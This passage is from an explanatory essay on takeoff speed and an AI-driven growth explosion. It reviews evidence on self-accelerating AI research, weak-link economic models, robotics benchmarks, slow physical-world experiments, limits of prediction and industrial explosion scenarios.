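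Much of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The time-horizon report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but it also included tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Mythos Preview usually beat people in Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, unlike the models in METR's test-design task, possibly because an experiment's result soon shows whether it was a good choice, while a new test may look sensible and still measure nothing of interest.

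### Whether the measurements conflict with the 9 per cent estimate

METR's finding and the 9 per cent estimate can both be right. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that METR's figures imply that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, a steady loop with a strength of only 0.41 would eventually produce that speed-up, as long as the numbers of chips and staff kept growing. A doubling of the pace therefore does not prove that the acceleration could sustain itself.

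The 9 per cent is also an average that starts in February 2025, when AI gave researchers little measurable help, while METR compared the latest year with the period before it. Lifland and colleagues argue that recent ECI points must each have added more research effort than earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine of the 16 points, each of those nine would have added about 15 per cent, just enough to reach the threshold.

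Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large a speed-up by November. Cotra says a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but whether it will compound is uncertain. If the loop is below 1, the pace would rise to a new level and stay there, and one year of data is too little to distinguish this from the early part of an explosion.

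The missing measurement is how much one more point of capability adds to research effort. A company could measure this by randomly assigning different generations of AI to similar research teams with the same staff and computing power. If the newer model scores five points higher and each point adds 9 per cent, the teams using it should work as though they had 1.5 times the research effort. At the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, the factor would be nearly 2.2. Another group with the older model but twice the staff and computing power would show how much progress doubling the effort brings.

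The teams would have to work on real training methods and confirm their best results in large models, since small tests can miss the improvements that matter most. The company would also have to repeat the experiment with each new generation, because the gain per point is probably changing. Cunningham and colleagues have asked for a randomised trial of this kind. It would be expensive, and the companies best able to run it have commercial reasons to keep the results secret.

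## Whether the slowest tasks hold back economic growth

Even if AI research kept speeding itself up, the economy might grow only slightly faster. Better software can reach millions of computers in a day, but a hospital also needs nurses, beds and operating theatres. Economists call essential tasks that improve slowly "weak links", because they cap total output however fast everything else improves.

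American history fits this idea. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) points out that US growth has stayed at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years, even with the arrival of electric power, antibiotics, computers and the internet. People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but their productivity has grown far less. Growth might also have slowed without these inventions, in which case AI may be the latest one to keep it at 2 per cent. Jones calls that view pessimistic but possible.

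### What free and unlimited work would add

Economists model weak links with the elasticity of substitution between tasks, s. When s is below 1, every task is essential. Suppose that x₁ is the output of the tasks AI can do, and x₂ is the output of all the others. Total output is then

Y = (a·x₁^((s−1)/s) + (1 − a)·x₂^((s−1)/s))^(s/(s−1))

Both x₁ and x₂ start at 1, so Y does too, and a is the share of spending that goes to the AI tasks at the start. With s = 0.5, the equation becomes much simpler:

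1/Y = a/x₁ + (1 − a)/x₂

If AI makes its tasks free and unlimited, x₁ goes to infinity and a/x₁ disappears. Since x₂ is still 1, Y rises to 1/(1 − a). For any s below 1, the result is

Y = (1 − a)^(s/(s−1))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so at s = 0.5, free and unlimited software would raise output by only about 2 per cent. If the free tasks made up half of all spending, output would double, and if they made up 90 per cent, it would rise tenfold. At this value of s, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, which also describes the limit on how much faster coding can speed up an engineer's whole project.

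Other values of s give very different answers. The table shows how many times larger output would become.

| Share of spending on the free tasks | s = 0.2 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

At s = 1 or above, making even one task unlimited would make total output infinite.

Economists don't agree on the right value of s. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3. It starts from estimates of how easily firms can replace workers with machines, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and argues that s must be lower. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5 and notes that published estimates range from below 1 to above it.

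The share of income spent on computers is evidence that s is below 1. Suppose that s = 0.5 and that the tasks receiving half of all spending become ten times as abundant. Output rises by 82 per cent, but those tasks become so cheap that they now receive only 9 per cent of spending. Computers have followed a similar pattern. Jones and Tonetti report that their share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, although a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. But those computers mostly did a fixed range of jobs, and the pattern may not hold for machines that keep taking over new ones.

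Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by only 19 per cent. The formula gives the same figure with s = 0.2.

However, the formula keeps the output of the other tasks fixed, as if the people AI replaces would add nothing to the rest of the economy. If they and their equipment could all move to the remaining tasks and work equally well there, the output of those tasks would double, and total output would rise by 138 per cent instead of 19. A software engineer can't quickly become an electrician, so the real figure would probably lie between the two, and would rise as people retrained.

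The gain also raises the level of output only once, so its effect on annual growth depends on how long it takes. A 19 per cent gain spread over 20 years adds about 0.9 percentage points a year, while a doubling over the same period adds 3.5. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the light bulb, which stopped adding to growth once everyone had it, although output per hour stayed higher. AI could have a more lasting effect if it also speeds up the discovery of new technology.

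### What automation has contributed since 1950

Jones and Tonetti used American economic data to estimate how much weak links matter. They relied mainly on official accounts of output, labour and capital in private business from 1950 to 2023. They also studied farming and four industries, including computers and software.

No official statistics show when machines took over each task, so the estimates come from ChatGPT. For each sector, it listed 100 or more necessary tasks that people could in principle do, then estimated how far machines had taken over each task at different dates. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7 per cent of the tasks that people still did.

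Total factor productivity, the part of output growth that additional workers and capital can't explain, grew by 1.2 per cent a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Capital's share of income averaged 35 per cent, so this advantage added 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.3 points a year, to productivity growth. People's improvement and all other causes together contributed roughly nothing.

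They then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no new tasks. At least 87 per cent of the later productivity growth would not have happened. The machines' existing tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, and the tasks that people still did would have held back the rest of the economy. If this is right, AI will raise growth mainly by taking over new tasks rather than by getting better at the ones machines already do.

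The figure of 87 per cent depends heavily on s. It falls to 57 per cent with s = 0.1 and rises to 134 per cent with s = 0.5, which would mean that productivity fell after 1950. The dates supplied by ChatGPT matter even more. If machines took over tasks at only half the estimated rate, their minimum advantage over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method no longer shows that automation mattered much. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

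### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also built a model of the future in which automation raises output, higher output pays for more research, and research leads to more automation. They ran it with two sets of numbers, one based on past trends in private business continuing and the other on machines everywhere improving as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

| | History continues | The whole economy behaves like computing |
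|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly advantage over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Strength of the feedback (explosive above 1) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% a year by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite shortly before 2060, if machines can do every task |

In the computing case, growth takes about 40 years to explode even though the feedback is twice as strong as an explosion requires, because machines must first take over nearly all the weak links. The case also starts with growth of 4.2 per cent a year, which is about double the usual American rate. That increase had not appeared in the growth figures.

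Even in the slow case, with a feedback strength of 0.95, growth would eventually settle at 19 per cent a year, though the economy would approach that rate extremely slowly. This result assumes that the population grows by 1 per cent a year forever. Long-run growth in the model is proportional to population growth, so with a constant population the acceleration would eventually fade.

Even a few permanently human tasks would eventually slow growth greatly. If machines could do 95 per cent of tasks without limit but never the other 5 per cent, output would rise about 3.6-fold with s = 0.3. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 per cent a year. Their examples of tasks that may stay human for decades include running a kindergarten class and rewiring an old building. If past trends continue, however, nobody could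 tell from growth figures whether some tasks will stay human permanently, because growth would look the same either way for 75 years.

These numbers come from the March 2026 draft, and other versions give different ones. In the January draft, income in the slow case was 19 per cent above trend in 2060, and freezing automation in 1950 would have removed essentially all later productivity growth. Jones's slides from May show growth in the computing case reaching 13 per cent instead of 9.6. The blog Bayesian Investor, which dates that rate to 2040, reports that the latest version of the paper uses s = 0.2. Weak links delay the acceleration in all the drafts, but differences this large within a few months are a good reason not to rely on any particular date.

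Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) looks for signs that an explosion has already begun. He defines a singularity as economic growth above 20 per cent a year, which is very fast but finite. He divides the economy into information and everything else, such as labour, energy and raw materials. Consumers may love their phones, he writes, but "they cannot eat the electronic output".

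In his model, the outcome depends on whether information can easily replace the other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, even very rapid progress in computing eventually stops affecting growth. If it is above 1, firms use more and more information capital, such as computers and software, which then helps to produce more of itself, and growth keeps rising. In one simulation, where capital improves by 10 per cent a year and the elasticity is 1.25, growth takes about 70 years to explode. It passes 20 per cent a year when capital receives about 80 per cent of income.

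Nordhaus derived six tests from this model and applied them to American data, most of which end between 2012 and 2015.

| What an approaching singularity should bring | Result |
|---|---|
| An elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous, since estimates are close to 1 |
| Rising productivity growth | Negative |
| A rising share of income for capital | Positive, but about 100 years away |
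| A capital stock that rises ever faster relative to output | Negative |
| A rising share of information capital in all capital | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
| Rapid productivity growth outside computing that official figures miss | Negative |

Four of the six tests were therefore negative or ambiguous. The list changed before Nordhaus published the final article in 2021. In an online discussion titled *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant counted seven tests, five of which had failed.

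According to Jones and Tonetti, capital's share of private business income rose from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023. This rise of about 0.4 percentage points a year is slightly slower than the trend Nordhaus used. If it continued, the share would reach 80 per cent around 2120.

Investment has changed far more. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* reports that the five largest cloud-computing companies invested roughly $380 billion in 2025. It cites estimates of $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027, which would be about 19 per cent of all private fixed investment in the United States. Nordhaus's projection for information capital extended the trend from 1960 to 2012, so it didn't allow for a jump like this. But the companies are spending because they expect a boom, and their investment doesn't show that one has begun.

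A deeper problem with the tests is that growth can accelerate without passing them. In Nordhaus's model, an explosion requires an elasticity above 1. In Jones and Tonetti's, an explosion can occur with an elasticity of 0.3, because machines take over the human tasks themselves. In one version of their slow case, growth speeds up for decades while capital's share of income stays close to 36 per cent. The failed tests are good evidence that no explosion was under way by about 2015, but we can't infer much from them about what would happen once machines could do most human work.

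### Objections to the slow forecast

Most critics of Jones and Tonetti accept that weak links exist but think AI will remove them faster than older machines did. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, considers their paper a reasonable account of past automation but notes that a growth economist would have recognised its basic parts ten years ago. He suggests several changes.

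One change to the model would be to let researchers target the bottlenecks. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. In a real economy, a bottleneck takes up a growing share of spending, so anyone who can automate it could profit greatly. Growth should therefore accelerate sooner than the model predicts. The incentive isn't new, though. Care for the elderly has been expensive for decades and machines still do little of it, which suggests that some bottlenecks last because they are hard to automate, not because nobody has tried.

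Coey also suggests adding digital workers, a stock of AI labour that companies could expand by investing in it. This would ease the model's main limit on growth, the slow increase in human labour. But machines in the model can already fully replace people in any task the machines can do, so a digital worker is in effect another machine. Adding digital workers changes the forecast only if AI can do tasks that only people can do in the model, or if companies can expand the stock of digital workers much faster than other capital.

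His objection about recursive self-improvement is stronger. Jones and Tonetti treat all research as one activity, in which ideas quickly get harder to find, so they can't represent AI research that speeds up further AI research. Korinek and colleagues admit a similar gap in their model. Even in their most extreme scenario, new ideas from AI add well under 1 per cent to labour productivity by 2030, but they say this is probably too low because the model leaves out important feedback between research and automation. A software explosion could therefore arrive much sooner than either model allows. The same weak links in the rest of the economy would still limit its effect on growth, unless better AI also helped to automate them.

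The blog Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, more than double Jones's fastest case, because it expects general-purpose robots to match human workers around 2030. If so, the value of s would hardly matter, since human labour would no longer limit growth. The logic is sound, and most of the disagreement is about how soon machines can do physical work.

People may also keep creating new work for themselves. Nordhaus describes a race between machines that take over old tasks and inventions that create new tasks, such as designing self-driving cars. People have kept up so far, but he points out that they could lose if superintelligent machines took over automating tasks.

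### If machines could do everything

Several authors, including Trammell and the economist Anton Korinek, have shown that growth could explode if AI automated the production of both goods and ideas, because machines could then build more machines.

Jones and Tonetti assume that firms invest 20 per cent of output, that machines wear out at 5 per cent a year, and that capital is worth 2.5 times a year's output. Each unit of capital therefore produces 0.4 units of output a year, of which 0.08 go into new machines. Since 0.05 units wear out, the stock of machines grows by 3 per cent a year. If machines could do everything and became twice as productive, the stock would grow by 16 minus 5, or 11 per cent a year. If they became five times as productive, it would grow by 35 per cent. Growth would therefore keep rising for as long as machines kept improving.

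Natural resources could then limit growth, since machines can't manufacture more land. The formula gives a rough ceiling on output if resources receive 5 per cent of all income and their supply stays fixed while everything else becomes unlimited. At s = 0.5, output could rise at most 20-fold, and an economy growing 30 per cent a year would reach that ceiling in about 11 years. The ceiling would be only 3.6-fold at s = 0.3, but 8,000-fold at s = 0.75.

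*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, argues that people who expect fixed resources to stop growth quickly rarely calculate how much growth those resources would allow. The calculation matters because the ceilings range from 3.6-fold to 8,000-fold. Any of these ceilings rules out a pure singularity, but a 20-fold rise within a few decades would still be far faster than any growth the United States has seen. At 2 per cent a year, income per person takes about 150 years to rise that much.

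Technology can also raise the ceiling by letting us use resources more efficiently. Nordhaus estimates that the energy needed for a calculation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. A house or a meal can't shrink in the same way, so savings on that scale are unlikely across the whole economy.

### Whether people will want that much computing

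Growth also depends on what people choose to buy as computing gets cheaper. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) argues that the future of AI depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, the percentage rise in the amount people buy when the price falls by one per cent. If it is above 1, total spending on computing rises as the price falls, and computing takes up a growing part of the economy. If it is below 1, spending falls. Quiggin says the elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that computing's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant.

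Small differences in elasticity have large effects over time when prices fall quickly. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014. If the price halves every year and the elasticity is 1.1, spending doubles in ten years and rises 32-fold in fifty. If the elasticity is 0.9, spending halves in ten years and falls to 1/32 of its original level in fifty.

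Quiggin sees two possible outcomes. Superintelligent agents could make AI grow so fast that it takes over the economy. Otherwise AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others largely unaffected. In that case people would still gain a great deal, but investors would lose most of the money they have put into data centres, and data centre construction would suddenly stop. In late November 2026 he found the second outcome slightly more plausible, but stressed that nobody can be sure.

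If the equipment that companies are expected to buy in 2027 lasted five years and investors wanted a return of 10 per cent, it would have to earn about $290 billion a year on top of running costs. Falling investment would slow AI research, because the feedback loop in that research may be too weak to sustain itself without a growing supply of chips.

But past demand for computing may not predict future demand well. Most of it came from people who used computers as tools, and each person has a limited need for such tools. If an AI can do a whole job, employers can spend on it the money they now pay the worker, and wages make up most of the economy's income. The elasticity could therefore rise well above 1 if AI agents became reliable enough to replace workers, but it could stay near 1 if people still had to supervise them closely.

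Quiggin's essay includes his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book on the singularity. His copy had taken six weeks to arrive from the United States, about as long as a book would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's day, although he could download many other books within minutes. Electronic books have since removed that weak link, but few other goods can avoid shipping so easily.

### Signs in the economy of 2026

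Published forecasts of AI's effect differ far more than usual. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. The economists Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points.

Korinek and colleagues, in a paper from a research institute at Anthropic, run different assumptions through one model, which makes such forecasts easier to compare. They do not assign probabilities to their three scenarios.

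| Scenario | American output in 2030, compared with no AI | Similar published forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Modest change | 1.6% higher | Acemoglu, whose estimate is slightly lower |
| Substantial change | 8.3% higher | Banks and consultancies in 2023 |
| Extreme change | 32% higher | Studies of growth after human-level AI |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15 per cent a year. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so it estimates only what AI could do to the economy through office work. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth stays below 15 per cent a year before 2040. Both models treat tasks as weak links, so the gap comes mostly from the speed of automation.

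The team also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much it will raise productivity. Using the median answers in the model raises its estimate of output in 2030 by about 8 per cent. The public therefore expects a substantial change, though most respondents probably have no special knowledge of how quickly firms can reorganise.

So far the effects on the American job market have been small, though AI use has grown rapidly. Overall economic growth was also about average in the spring of 2026. This fits the modest scenario but is only weak evidence against the other two, because almost all of the difference between the three appears after 2027. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* similarly warns that any lasting effect would probably take years to show up in employment, output or productivity figures.

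The investment boom makes growth figures harder to interpret, because spending on data centres counts towards a country's output as soon as companies build them, whether or not the AI inside makes anyone more productive. A rise in growth during 2026 or 2027 could therefore come from construction alone. Faster growth in output per hour in industries that use AI but don't build it, such as insurance, law and retail, would be better evidence that AI is raising productivity. If the extreme scenario is right, the economy will be about 30 per cent larger in 2030 than under modest change, a difference large enough to see despite disputes over measurement.

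## Whether fast progress in software spreads to the physical world

Economic growth depends on progress in many kinds of work, but AI faces much tighter limits in some fields than in others. A programmer can test new code in seconds, while a doctor may need years to find out whether a drug works. If AI improves fastest where tests are quick, it could become superhuman at programming and mathematics long before it changes much in medicine, building or care work.

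### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues' model divides AI capabilities into two groups. Narrow capabilities help improve AI software, and broad capabilities raise output in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop in AI research needs only narrow capabilities, so software could improve faster and faster while AI remained mediocre at most other work.

Broad capabilities might even improve more slowly during such an acceleration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each tenfold gain in software efficiency raises the percentage rate of software improvement by 60 per cent but halves the effect of a further 1 per cent improvement on broad capabilities. After each tenfold gain, those capabilities would improve at 1.6 × 0.5, or 0.8, times their previous rate.

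A shortage of data could cause this. Better algorithms and more chips may be enough for AI to surpass people at optimising code, but not at jobs that nobody has recorded in detail. The writer Tom Reed argues that in most fields outside coding, the data for superintelligence will come only from using AI throughout the economy. If so, the slow spread of AI through firms would also slow its progress at the work those firms do.

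Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. A narrow acceleration would produce this result, but so would broad AI abilities that firms had not yet learned to use.

Narrow progress can also spread to other fields. An AI trained to do well on research benchmarks might discover a way for models to learn from a handful of examples during use, which would help with almost any job.

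### Growth spurts

Some parts of AI research are also easier to speed up than others. A kernel is a small program that does basic calculations on a chip. If a kernel runs at 50 per cent of the chip's maximum speed, even a superintelligence could only double its speed. Such progress could look explosive for a few months and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

A spurt can also end because the part being improved has become a small share of the total. Suppose two steps each use half of the computing power in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. At first, a 1 per cent gain in that step makes the whole run about 0.5 per cent more efficient. Once the step is ten times as efficient, it uses an eleventh of the computing power, and another 1 per cent gain improves the run by about 0.09 per cent.

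Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and least with designing new kinds of model. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, makes a similar forecast. He thinks AI will be superhuman at engineering large systems of chips within a few years. This would make experiments much easier, but he doesn't expect it to produce models that are "dramatically different in nature".

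ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, estimates how much difference this would make to the date of an explosion. The model separates two research skills. One is finding improvements in small experiments that also work in large models, which AI can practise because a large training run shows whether it was right. The other is judging whether a better test score means a more useful model, which is much harder to check. If AI gets better at both equally fast, the model predicts AI that outperforms top experts in June 2027. If it learns the harder skill at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029. These inputs are guesses, but they suggest that a serious weakness in hard-to-check research might delay an explosion by less than two years.

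### How long a test takes

Delays are longer outside computing. Quinn (2026) argues in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics* that debates about the speed of an intelligence explosion neglect how quickly a machine can act on the world and observe the result. A coding agent can build a program and read detailed error messages in milliseconds. To test an idea in biology, it might have to hire someone to order a protein from a laboratory and then wait for it.

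Round figures show how large the differences are.

| Test | Time for one result | Results in a year, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Run a program or check a short proof | 1 second | 32 million |
| Make and test a new protein | 3 weeks | 17 |
| Manufacture a new chip | 3 months | 4 |
| Run a late-stage drug trial | 3 years | One third |

The figure for chips comes from George Hotz, whose company comma sells driver-assistance devices. In his blog post *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), he points out that people are "barely in the loop" during those three months, so faster thinking wouldn't shorten them. His other examples include suppliers who send the wrong part, devices that fail after 20 minutes, and cheap freight from China that takes three weeks by sea. He considers all these problems manageable but says human speed usually isn't what limits the work.

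Quinn applies the same reasoning to an old fear that an AI could go from roughly human ability to destructive nanotechnology in seconds. To do that, the AI would have to design the technology correctly on the first attempt. If it needed trial and error, as engineers nearly always do, the speed of its experiments would limit how fast it could progress.

### The evidence from 2026

Ideas can be tested faster in mathematics than in most fields, and AI has transformed it. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

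The work behind OpenAI's October release was also cheap. The company gave a model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372 of them. For 42 per cent of the problems, it supplied a complete proof that a computer can check. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million. By comparison, developing a single new drug typically costs around $1 billion or more.

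These results have not yet changed anything outside mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of them. One is a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies, but the improvement is so slight that he did not expect anyone to use it soon. He had no doubt that some of the new ideas would prove useful once mathematicians understood them.

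Robotics is a better test of whether progress spreads, because the language models that write code and proofs can now also control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a trial in which models controlled a simulated humanoid, with five practice attempts at each of ten tasks. After practice, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and never failed at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together put only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

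Real robots are improving quickly too. The robotics company XDOF had language models control two-armed robots in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The best success rate rose from 19.6 to 41.2 per cent in two months, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site 量子位. The latest model could unfold a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

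Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several robot benchmarks. On the five it has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in a year, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Playground's business is evaluating robot models, so it benefits from interest in the field, but XDOF's results are consistent with its findings.

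OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is good evidence that progress in software can spread to the physical world. When OpenAI released the model in September, it emphasised how well the model used computers, including for 3D design. A week later, an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm, and after five tries it painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, as Kai Williams (2026) describes in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

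Robots also need better bodies, not just better control, and these depend on slow laboratory work. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* describes several attempts to make artificial muscles, including a material that contracts when a current runs through it but needs a very high voltage.

Factories also need robots that rarely fail. In November Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. At that success rate, a robot handling one part a minute would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift.

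In education, knowledge of a subject has not reliably turned into better teaching. Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 gave conflicting results:

| Trial | Result |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Sierra Leone | Eight weeks of teacher-led use raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress |
| Oreopoulos and Low, 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Small gains, similar to those from the same software without an AI tutor |
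| Liu and colleagues, 30 instructors at an American university | Access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations |

How schools and students used the tutors may explain much of the difference. Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, whereas students in Tennessee rarely used the tutor. A developer can improve a tutor's answers overnight, but needs weeks or months to learn whether a change helps students.

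Drug development is slower still. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says the first phase of clinical trials takes several months, the second up to two years and the third one to four years. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to design a drug for a fatal lung disease and had a candidate after about 18 months. Four years later, it published the results of a trial with 71 patients.

The FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024, slightly more than its ten-year average of about 46. These approvals are weak evidence about the effect of today's AI, because researchers began developing those drugs long before today's models existed.

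### Limits on prediction

Better thinking may also improve some forecasts only a little. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) treats intelligence as the ability to predict the future and plan for it, and argues that huge increases in computing power would improve that ability only modestly.

One reason is chaos, the tendency of tiny errors to grow exponentially in some systems. The time for which a forecast stays useful is roughly

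T = ln(E/e)/λ

Here e is the error in the starting measurement, E is the largest error the forecaster can accept, and λ is the rate at which errors grow. Because T depends on the logarithm of e, each equal increase in T requires dividing e by the same factor again.

The paper's example is an object whose position each second is the square of its previous position, minus 1.9. If someone measures the starting position to within a ten-billionth of a metre, a forecast of the object's position fails after 49 seconds. With a measurement a million times more accurate, it fails after 74 seconds, so each tenfold gain in accuracy adds only about four seconds. According to research cited in the paper, local weather forecasts can never reach beyond 15 or 16 days, however much data or intelligence the forecaster has.

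Hurricane forecasts support part of this argument. Google DeepMind's latest model makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. A one-day gain is small compared with the growth in AI's other abilities, but it is still valuable because it gives people more time to leave. The gain came from a better model, not from measuring the atmosphere a million times more accurately, so chaos did not limit the earlier forecasts.

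The paper's other argument is that the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead. Its evidence comes from the chess program Stockfish, which chose moves in 100 half-finished games. Once Stockfish was examining more than about 500,000 positions, doubling the number changed its choice only about 5 per cent of the time.

This shows diminishing returns to one method of search, but not necessarily to intelligence. AlphaZero beat Stockfish decisively while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second, because it was better at judging which ones mattered. According to the paper itself, finding a better move 5 per cent of the time is enough to win 60 to 70 per cent of games.

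Machines can also achieve a lot without long forecasts. If someone measured the position of the object in the paper's example every ten seconds, each forecast would only need to cover ten seconds. Pilots similarly correct their course as they fly through turbulence. Chaos would stop a superintelligence from forecasting the weather or the stock market years ahead, but it would limit a machine that builds bridges or treats patients much less, because the machine could keep checking the results and adjusting.

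### How the physical world could speed up

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests a way to measure how far progress spreads. The measure is how many years of progress, at the average pace of the past 20 years, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in one calendar year if AI did all their intellectual work.

Parallel experiments could raise that number. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest of 1,024 temperature settings at which a reaction works, and each test takes three weeks. Testing one setting at a time and halving the range after each result takes ten tests and 30 weeks. Testing 31 settings at a time takes 62 tests but only six weeks. Running 1,023 tests at once takes three weeks. More equipment can therefore save a lot of time, but it can't bring the total below the length of one test.

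Simulation can avoid even that wait when scientists know the relevant rules well enough to program them. Engineers simulate a chip extensively before manufacturing it, so they need few of those three-month rounds. But nobody can yet simulate a human body well enough to replace a drug trial.

AI could also direct human workers before robots are ready to replace them. A builder, for example, could receive step-by-step instructions through a headset on the best way to do each job. Some supporters of this idea estimate that instructions could double each worker's output and that better management could triple the output of firms. If AI also took over office jobs and the number of people doing physical work doubled as a result, total physical output would rise about tenfold. The management estimate is the most doubtful because it relies on average firms catching up with the best ones, which may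 owe part of their lead to better machines.

The largest effect would come from robots building more robots, a process some people call an industrial explosion. It is the slowest of the feedback loops in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*.

Existing factories give a rough idea of how fast physical production could grow. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using buildings and equipment worth about $5.4 trillion. If all of that output had been new factories and machines, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Better management by AI might reduce this to one year. The estimate is optimistic, because a food factory can't make machine tools, and new factories also need mines, power stations and roads.

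Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Experience in other industries suggests that the cost would halve after one to five doublings in the number of robots, and halving the cost would double the growth rate. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks, which gives a rough guide to the maximum speed. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase in robots would take if the doubling time never fell below six weeks.

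| Time for the first doubling | Cost halves with every doubling | Cost halves every 3 doublings | Cost halves every 5 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.6 years | 5.4 years | 7.5 years |
| 6 years | 12 years | 32 years | 45 years |

The number of robots in the world last doubled in six years, and at that pace a thousandfold increase would take 60 years. An industrial explosion could therefore be very fast by historical standards and still take decades. The times in the table apply only if robots can already do every physical job in the process, from mining to repairs.

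## How law, politics and culture slow and steer technology

An industrial explosion would also need people's permission. Companies need land and permits to build factories, mines and data centres, and local residents can often stop them from building. Hospitals and courts cannot use a machine that their rules forbid, even if it works perfectly.

Law, politics and culture can delay a technology, redirect it to other places and uses, or lead a society to refuse it permanently. A delay would postpone a singularity, and redirection would change who reached it first. Preventing one would require every society to refuse the technology permanently.

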